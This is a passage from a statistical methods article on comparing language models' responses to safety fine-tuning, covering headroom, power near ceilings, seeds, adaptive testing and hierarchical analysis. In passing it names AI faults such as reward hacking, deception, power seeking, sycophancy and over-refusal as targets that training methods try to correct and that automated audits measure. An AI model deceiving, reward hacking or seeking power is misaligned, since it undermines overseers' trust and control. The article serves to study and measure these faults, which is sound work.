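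The recalculation also covers an unusually favourable set of runs. At the usual threshold of 30, misalignment fell in 73 of these 75 runs, compared with 115 of 160 in the main analysis. If the 75 runs are among the 160 and had the same outcomes there, misalignment fell in only 42 of the other 85, about what we'd expect by chance. The recalculation therefore shows that the result is stable where the effect is clear, but runs with less clear effects are the most likely to be sensitive to the threshold.

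### Ten faults and few shared models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was designed more carefully than the other studies to avoid floors and ceilings. The researchers used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The researchers used a model for a given fault only if it scored between 5% and 90% on every benchmark for that fault. They set the lower limit because a model that scores near zero may lack the ability to behave well, in which case alignment training may not help.

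Each method's score is the share of headroom it closed, combined across three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero if any one benchmark does not improve. The table gives the best result for each fault.

| Model | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Reward hacking 96%, prompt injection 79%, sycophancy 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Deception 82% |
| Phi-4-mini | Jailbreaks 67%, privacy violation 57% |
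| Olmo-3-7B | Social bias 60%, concealing uncertainty 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Power seeking 41%, hallucination 40% |

We can't tell from this table which model responds best to alignment training, because no two models share a fault. Qwen's results alone range from 26% to 96%, so the results evidently depend heavily on the fault. The geometric mean also hides large differences between benchmarks. For sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its combined score of 26% implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. Each figure is the best of many attempts, about 150 for a typical fault, which biases it upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

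To test whether the methods work on other models, the researchers applied one leading method for each fault to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Each method improved the larger model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is good evidence that the methods aren't specific to one model, but it doesn't show that they work equally well at both sizes.

In four of the ten pairs, the larger model also came from a different family. For example, Chen and colleagues went from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion for power seeking. They also chose each method partly by its score on the unseen benchmark with the smaller model. That choice favours methods that were lucky on the smaller model, so a method that worked equally well on both would tend to look slightly worse on the larger one. A second set of unseen questions would remove this bias, and measuring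 the change in log-odds for each model would account for their different starting scores.

### Two larger models on the same audit

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, this time trying to correct ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. They measured the results with Petri, an automated audit in which one language model tries to draw out bad behaviour from another. A judge then rates each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower scores are safer.

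| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Average score after | 4.92 | 4.30 |
| Fall | 1.28 | 2.24 |
| Share of headroom closed | 25% | 40% |

Qwen started with the worse average and finished with the better one, so it improved more under any increasing rescaling of these averages, though rescaling the individual ratings before averaging them could change the order. Neither model was close to the safe limit of 1. The difference is clearer than most in these studies, but the two models didn't receive the same training. The agents searched separately for each model, so Qwen may respond better to training, or its agents may have found a better method.

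The comparison also depends on the researchers' decision to reject any method that made a model significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal). On their combined score for the ten behaviours, the best accepted methods scored 38.66 for Qwen and 21.61 for GLM. Among methods rejected for over-refusal alone, the best for Qwen scored 42.81. GLM's best rejected method, which also failed on over-refusal, scored 48.02. A study that ignored over-refusal but kept the other checks could therefore have ranked GLM first.

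A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit, even for a single model. Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit deception in Gemma-2-2B, testing methods from different points in the benchmark ranking. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The last two scores are within the margin of error of each other, so the top method's extra benchmark gains brought no measurable improvement on this more open-ended test.

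In another experiment, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Both percentages measure change from the same early version, so the released model would still show more improvement if the audit score were rescaled in any way that preserved the order of scores. The automated method left a gap a quarter larger than full alignment training did (35% against 28%). The true difference may be larger still, because Chen and colleagues used the same audit to pick the best of more than 50 attempts.

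## How should a comparison across models be designed and analysed?

Many of the ambiguities in recent fine-tuning studies date from before the analysis. Either the test had few items that the safest models could fail, or the researchers trained each model only once. A researcher planning a new comparison can avoid many of them by working in this order:

1. State which meaning of "responded better" the study will test, on which scale, and how small a difference matters.
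2. In a pilot, measure every starting model and train at least one of them, to see roughly where scores begin and how far they move.
3. Choose items whose difficulty spans the range of all the models, both before and after training.
4. Estimate the difficulty of those items from other models' responses.
5. Keep a shared set of anchor items that every version of every model answers.
6. Calculate how many items and training runs the study needs, then train each starting model with several seeds.
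7. Measure the baselines afresh alongside the trained models, so that pilot scores that were high or low by chance don't distort the gains.

### Choosing the items

The research question should be chosen first because it determines which items belong in the test. A researcher who wants to know how much harm the training prevents needs items that resemble real requests, even if the safest models pass nearly all of them. Finding out which model's propensity moved further requires items that every version sometimes fails, even if users rarely make such requests. A study of both questions usually needs two sets of items.

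For the second question, the range of difficulty matters more than the number of items. Models L and H start at θ = 0 and θ = 3. If training raises each by 1 logit, the difference between their estimated gains on 400 items of difficulty 0 has a standard error of 0.47 logits. If the 400 items are instead split evenly among difficulties 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the standard error falls to 0.27. A test with only items of difficulty 0 would need about 1,200 of them to reach the same standard error.

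The difficulty estimates should come from models outside the study. Otherwise, the same chance failure can affect both an item's estimated difficulty and the score of the model that failed it. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) excluded the six models they planned to test and those models' close relatives, which left 102 for calibration. They also warn that all items that no calibration model passes get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't separate models better than any in the calibration set. A safety study therefore needs some calibration models at least as safe as the trained models are likely to become.

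Routine filters can remove test items that a study needs. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, drop items with an average accuracy above 95% because they barely separate existing models. A study of harmful fine-tuning should keep such items, since a model that passes them all before fine-tuning may fail them afterwards.

Anchor items connect results from different item sets. If the pilot shows that the test is too easy and the researcher adds harder prompts, the anchors' difficulties in the old and new analyses show how far to shift and stretch one scale to match the other. Li and colleagues divide a large benchmark into groups of at least 100 items and fit each group separately. Every model answered every item, so they align the groups through the models instead of through shared items.

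### Power near the ceiling

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. For a model whose safe rate goes from p₀ to p₁ on n items of similar difficulty, the standard error of the log-odds gain, treating the two runs as independent, is

√(1 / [n p₀(1 − p₀)] + 1 / [n p₁(1 − p₁)])

Dividing the gain by its standard error gives a z-score, and a value above about 2 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The table shows what happens when training raises the log-odds by exactly 1.

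| Safe rate before | Safe rate after | Expected failures in 400 items | z-score with 400 items | Items needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80.3% | 160 to 79 | 6.2 | 82 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 80 to 34 | 4.6 | 151 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 40 to 16 | 3.3 | 295 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 20 to 8 | 2.3 | 590 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 4 to 1.5 | 1.0 | 2,920 |

The same gain in propensity is unmistakable in the first model and invisible in the last. A study that found a significant effect in the first and none in the last would have no evidence that they responded differently. (The last row is only a rough guide, because the formula is unreliable when failures are so few.)

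Comparing two gains takes many more items than detecting one. In the running example, model B's log-odds rose by 1.28 and model A's by 0.98. With 400 items, the difference of 0.30 has a standard error of 0.37. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 4,900 items for each model. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the power to detect a difference between two models' scores and can simulate cases in which the same items are hard for both.

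### What pairing adds

The table does not account for both versions of a model answering the same items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that analysing the difference on each item reduces the variance of the estimated difference whenever the two versions tend to score low on the same items. If the two sets of item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this analysis halves the variance of the estimate.

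When items are matched, the evidence comes from the items whose outcome changes. In the best case, training makes some unsafe outcomes safe and no safe outcomes unsafe. Matching then raises the z-score for the difference in raw rates from 6.4 to 10.1 for the model that started at 60%, but only from 1.1 to 1.6 for the model that started at 99%.

The second model has too few failures to correct. If training had no effect, each changed item would be as likely to become unsafe as safe, so four changes would all go the same way one time in eight. A model that fails four of 400 items therefore can't show a significant improvement on this test even if training corrects all four. It would need at least six failures, all corrected, since six changes would all go the same way 3% of the time.

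Adding more easy items is a poor remedy. With 2,920 easy items, the 99% model's expected failures would fall from 29 to 11 after training, but a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would add about 58 false alarms to each count. A larger easy test also can't show whether training helped with harder requests. Writing a hundred prompts that the model fails about half the time would take less work and be more informative.

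Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces a different part of the error, the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this variation. Doing so changes the behaviour under study, and in another example it triples the variation between questions, which more responses per question cannot remove.

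The analysis must treat repeated answers to the same prompt as a group, and do the same for prompts that paraphrase each other or share a template. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error.

### Seeds and controls

Adding test items can't remove the uncertainty that comes from training each model only once. Fraser and colleagues found a standard deviation between seeds of about four percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 0.23 logits. With one seed per model, including this variation raises the standard error of the difference in gains between L and H on the test with varied items from 0.27 to 0.42. With five seeds per model, it is about 0.31. With one seed per model and an unlimited number of items, it would still be 0.33, so five runs per model on 400 items give a more precise comparison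 than one run on any number of items.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes several safeguards, taken from an earlier study by Kaplan, that suit fine-tuning experiments. One is a null test, which compares two sets of responses from the same unchanged model, so any difference must come from the measurement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that such differences depend heavily on the benchmark. When they retested the same hosted models, scores changed on a median of 2.8% of items in Do-Not-Answer but 25% in TruthfulQA, where the judge applies a threshold to a similarity score.

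A positive control is a change with a known effect. For a safety test, it could be a system prompt that demands maximum caution. If even this prompt leaves a model's score unchanged, the test probably can't detect an improvement in that model, so an unchanged score after training is only weak evidence that the training had no effect.

Hosted models also need fresh baselines, because a provider may alter a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared one hosted model's answers with its answers from two months earlier. The scores differed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, while the researchers expected 2.0% from ordinary variation in that model.

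### Adaptive testing, step by step

If models differ widely, no fixed test suits them all. Adaptive testing chooses each item according to the model's earlier responses. ATLAS, the method of Li and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Start with a provisional θ of 0 and give the model the item whose difficulty is closest to it.
2. Score the response and update θ, using a prior so that the estimate stays finite.
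3. Calculate how much Fisher information each unused item would provide at the new θ.
4. Pick one of the five most informative items at random and give it to the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen threshold, with a minimum of 30 items and a maximum of 500.

Hofmann and colleagues developed Fluid Benchmarking, which always picks the most informative item next and usually stops after a fixed number of items. They used it to measure six models on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks during pretraining. Their study resembles a fine-tuning study because it measures the same model repeatedly as training changes it.

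With 100 items per benchmark, random selection gave erratic training curves, averaging 19.8 on a measure of jumps between successive versions. Adaptive selection reduced this to 6.1. Estimating θ from random items reduced it only to 17.8, so the choice of items produced most of the improvement. In one model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off over the last 30% of training, while θ from adaptive items kept rising. In another, the number of items needed for a given precision rose from about 20 at the start of training to over 80 midway.

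ATLAS draws on results from more than 3,000 models and selects test items adaptively. On HellaSwag, it used 41 items on average, and its estimates of θ differed from those based on all 5,600 items by an average of 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. But it stopped testing when the standard error reached 0.1, which implies an average error of only about 0.08, so the standard errors seem to have been too small. One likely reason is that adaptive selection favours items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high by chance. Researchers who relied on these standard errors to compare fine-tuning gains could mistake noise for a real difference.

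Two studies in 2026 applied adaptive testing to safety benchmarks. In one, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues calibrated the items on three-quarters of their models and tested the method on the rest. About ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with errors 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. With 25 items, errors were 4% to 21% lower. With 50, random subsets matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the study's eight benchmarks.

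Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings instead. The table gives the rank correlation with the full benchmark for ten held-out models, averaged over many random splits.

| Benchmark | Items used | Adaptive items | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
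| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random selection even when it used a quarter of the benchmark. Scoring random items with θ also gave 0.97, so the problem was how the method chose items. The researchers set ten models aside, which left 19 for calibration, probably too few to identify the informative items among 11,435. Adaptive testing helps most when the number of items is very small and the calibration is good, and a researcher who can run 50 items or more may gain little from it.

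### Why a good ranking test may measure change badly

Both safety studies chose items to reproduce the full benchmark's scores or rankings, and such items may not be the best for measuring the effect of training. Suppose every existing model fails a prompt that the new training teaches models to pass. These methods would discard the prompt because it is useless for ranking existing models, but it is ideal for measuring the training's effect. Conversely, an item about copyright may separate models well because developers have different policies, but training on fraud and malware wouldn't change how models respond to it.

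Ranking models is also easier than estimating a small difference in their gains. The most relevant evidence on change comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who compared each model's θ on a 40-item test with its earlier value. This check detected 84% of the runs in which a system prompt had made the model more cautious on every item, but the typical shift in those runs was far larger than the difference between A's and B's gains.

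Adaptive testing also has a drawback for before-and-after comparisons, because it usually gives the two versions of a model different items. The comparison then loses the benefit of pairing, and the estimated gain depends on the assumption that training left the relative difficulty of items unchanged. If training raised L's log-odds by 2 on easy items only, as in the earlier example, the trained model's estimated θ would be 2 from the easy items and 0 from the hard ones. An adaptive test would give a value in between, depending on how many of each it used.

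For a small study, a fixed test with blocks of items at several difficulty levels is usually the safer choice. A larger study could give every model version the same anchor items and add adaptive items for precision. Researchers could also choose items by how much scores on them changed when other models received similar training. They should not use the study's own models for this, because selecting items whose scores rose by chance would inflate the measured gains.

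### Predicting difficulty from the text

Finding enough hard items can be expensive, because estimating difficulty normally requires responses from many models. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, reduce this cost by predicting difficulty from an item's wording, which they call amortised calibration. A language model converts each item into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula predicts difficulty from those numbers. They fit the formula to the responses of 172 models on 22 datasets, including safety items from AIR-Bench. The predicted difficulties described the models' responses about as well as difficulties estimated separately for each item.

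They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It generates 64 candidates, and the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target is kept. The predicted difficulty was within 0.15 of the target on average, but this doesn't measure how hard the questions actually were. As a further check, they gave 35 models new questions in the style of AIR-Bench. Among the eight models held out from calibration, θ estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with θ estimated from the original ones.

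A large item bank matters most for adaptive testing. In simulations, adaptive selection needed on average 53% fewer questions than random selection to reach the same reliability. On AIR-Bench, 31 adaptively selected questions were enough to reach the target reliability when the bank held more than 5,000, but not when it was much smaller.

In a fine-tuning study, this method is best used to search for candidate items in a difficulty range where the pilot had few items. The researcher should then measure their difficulty on real models, because a formula fitted to past models may fail on the hardest requests, where it has the fewest examples. Prompts written by a language model also need human review to confirm that they are harmful.

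### A hierarchical model of the effects

With several starting models, seeds and repeated responses, a researcher can estimate all the effects together. A hierarchical model treats related effects, such as the gains of different language models, as draws from a common distribution. The item-effect model described earlier can be extended to give the log-odds that model m, trained with seed s, responds safely to item i:

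θₘ − bᵢ + cₘᵢ + t(gₘ + ζᵢ + uₘₛ)

As before, θₘ is the starting propensity, bᵢ the item's difficulty, ζᵢ the extra gain on item i, and t changes from 0 to 1 with training. The other terms are:

- cₘᵢ is how much easier or harder this model finds the item than its difficulty predicts, both before and after training.
- gₘ is the model's gain on an average item, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_g.

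- uₘₛ is the deviation of one training run from the model's average gain, with standard deviation σ_u.

The term cₘᵢ represents the pairing of items. Leaving out such terms can inflate the standard error of a difference between models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. When the analysis allowed for differences between subjects but not between questions, the standard error was 0.0157, almost as large as if the models had answered different questions. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 0.0130. That analysis used a linear model for right-or-wrong answers, and Mandujano Reyes recommends checking such results with a logistic model like the one above. Near a ceiling, the logistic model should be the main analysis.

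The most important number for comparing models is σ_g, the spread of the true gains. If the average gain is 1 logit and σ_g is 0.3, about 95% of models like those in the study would gain between 0.4 and 1.6 logits. If σ_g is close to zero, the models gain almost the same amount in log-odds, so any differences in their raw gains come mainly from their starting scores. Comparing σ_g with σ_u shows whether changing the starting model matters more than changing the seed.

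### What a few models can support

Four starting models are too few to estimate σ_g well. Even if the researcher measured every gain perfectly, an estimate of 0.3 from four models would be compatible with a true value from 0.17 to 1.1. With 12 models, the range would be 0.21 to 0.51. Extra prompts and seeds don't narrow these ranges.

An estimate of zero is particularly easy to misread. Mandujano Reyes found in simulations that software could report no variation between groups of questions that did differ. Similarly, if the true σ_g is 0.3 and each model's gain has a standard error of 0.22, as in the five-seed design, an analysis of four models will estimate σ_g as zero about one time in five.

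Researchers who want to conclude that models respond equally should therefore decide in advance how large a difference they consider negligible, then check whether the whole interval for the difference falls within that margin. With the same five-seed design, the 90% interval normally used for this purpose would extend about 0.5 logits either side of the estimate, so even identical measured gains couldn't show that the true gains were within 0.4 logits of each other.

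Comparing every pair of models makes researchers more likely to make the opposite mistake, which is finding a difference that doesn't exist. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations of four equally good models, which form six pairs, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, while a standard correction kept the rate near 4%. On the real data, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. The correction should cover every comparison the researchers made, including those they don't report.

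A hierarchical model also pulls imprecise gains towards the average. The weight on a model's own data is

σ_g² / (σ_g² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of that model's gain. Suppose that the average gain is 1 logit, σ_g is 0.3, and two models each have an estimated gain of 2. If one started at 60% on 400 items, its weight is about 0.68 and its adjusted gain is 1.7. If the other started at 99%, its weight is about 0.04 and its adjusted gain is 1.04. The second model would look like an average responder, but almost all of that conclusion would come from the other models. Researchers should report each model's separate estimate next to the adjusted one.

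### Zero counts

When a model has no failures, the usual interval, based on the normal distribution, has a width of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior. For zero failures in 400 items, both put the upper limit of the misbehaviour rate at just over 0.9%. (The earlier figure of 0.75% comes from a one-sided limit.)

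These methods give similar upper limits, but the estimated log-odds still depend on the prior. With no failures in 400 items, the median estimate of the log-odds is 6.4 under a uniform prior and about 7.5 under the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. This difference of 1.1 logits is as large as many training effects, so researchers should report only a minimum gain for a model that finishes with no failures.

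### What to report

Readers can check most of these problems for themselves if a study reports the following:

- The number of items that were safe both times, newly safe, newly unsafe and unsafe both times, for every model, seed and block of difficulty, with incoherent and unscored responses counted separately
- Each model's effect in percentage points and in log-odds, with intervals that allow for both items and seeds
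- Results for each block of difficulty, and for items that do and don't resemble the training data
- Changes in over-refusal and in general capability, measured on separate tests
- The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model before and after training
- Whether the ranking of models is the same in percentage points and log-odds, and whether it would survive every order-preserving change of scale

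The counts are the most useful item on this list. Readers can use them to calculate every measure of change, along with a standard error that accounts for pairing, and to see whether an effect depends on only three or four prompts. They can't do this from percentages alone. If a study uses several responses per prompt, publishing the individual scores serves the same purpose.

### When a table is enough

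Many studies don't need item response theory or a hierarchical model. A company choosing between two fine-tuned models needs only their final safe rates, over-refusal rates and capability scores. A study of mechanisms can also use a simple table if one model starts lower and finishes clearly higher in every difficulty block, and the result holds across seeds. A more elaborate analysis would add assumptions without changing the answer.

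Models of item difficulty are also unnecessary for a single evaluation that is cheap to run in full. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the whole benchmark in such cases to avoid the work and assumptions of calibration. Their evaluation of 29 models on SafetyBench and WMDP, with about 370,000 multiple-choice answers, cost roughly $100. A fine-tuning study with four starting models, five seeds and 400 items needs only 9,600 responses. Longer answers and a judge would cost more per response, but adaptive testing would still save little compared with the cost of 20 training runs.

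With only two or three starting models, a hierarchical estimate of σ_g depends mostly on its prior, and separate gains for each model are easier to interpret. The fuller analysis is worthwhile with a dozen or more starting models, or when effects differ so much between items that averages over the test could mislead. Calibrating items is worth the effort for a laboratory that will use the same test on every new model, since it can reuse the work in many evaluations.
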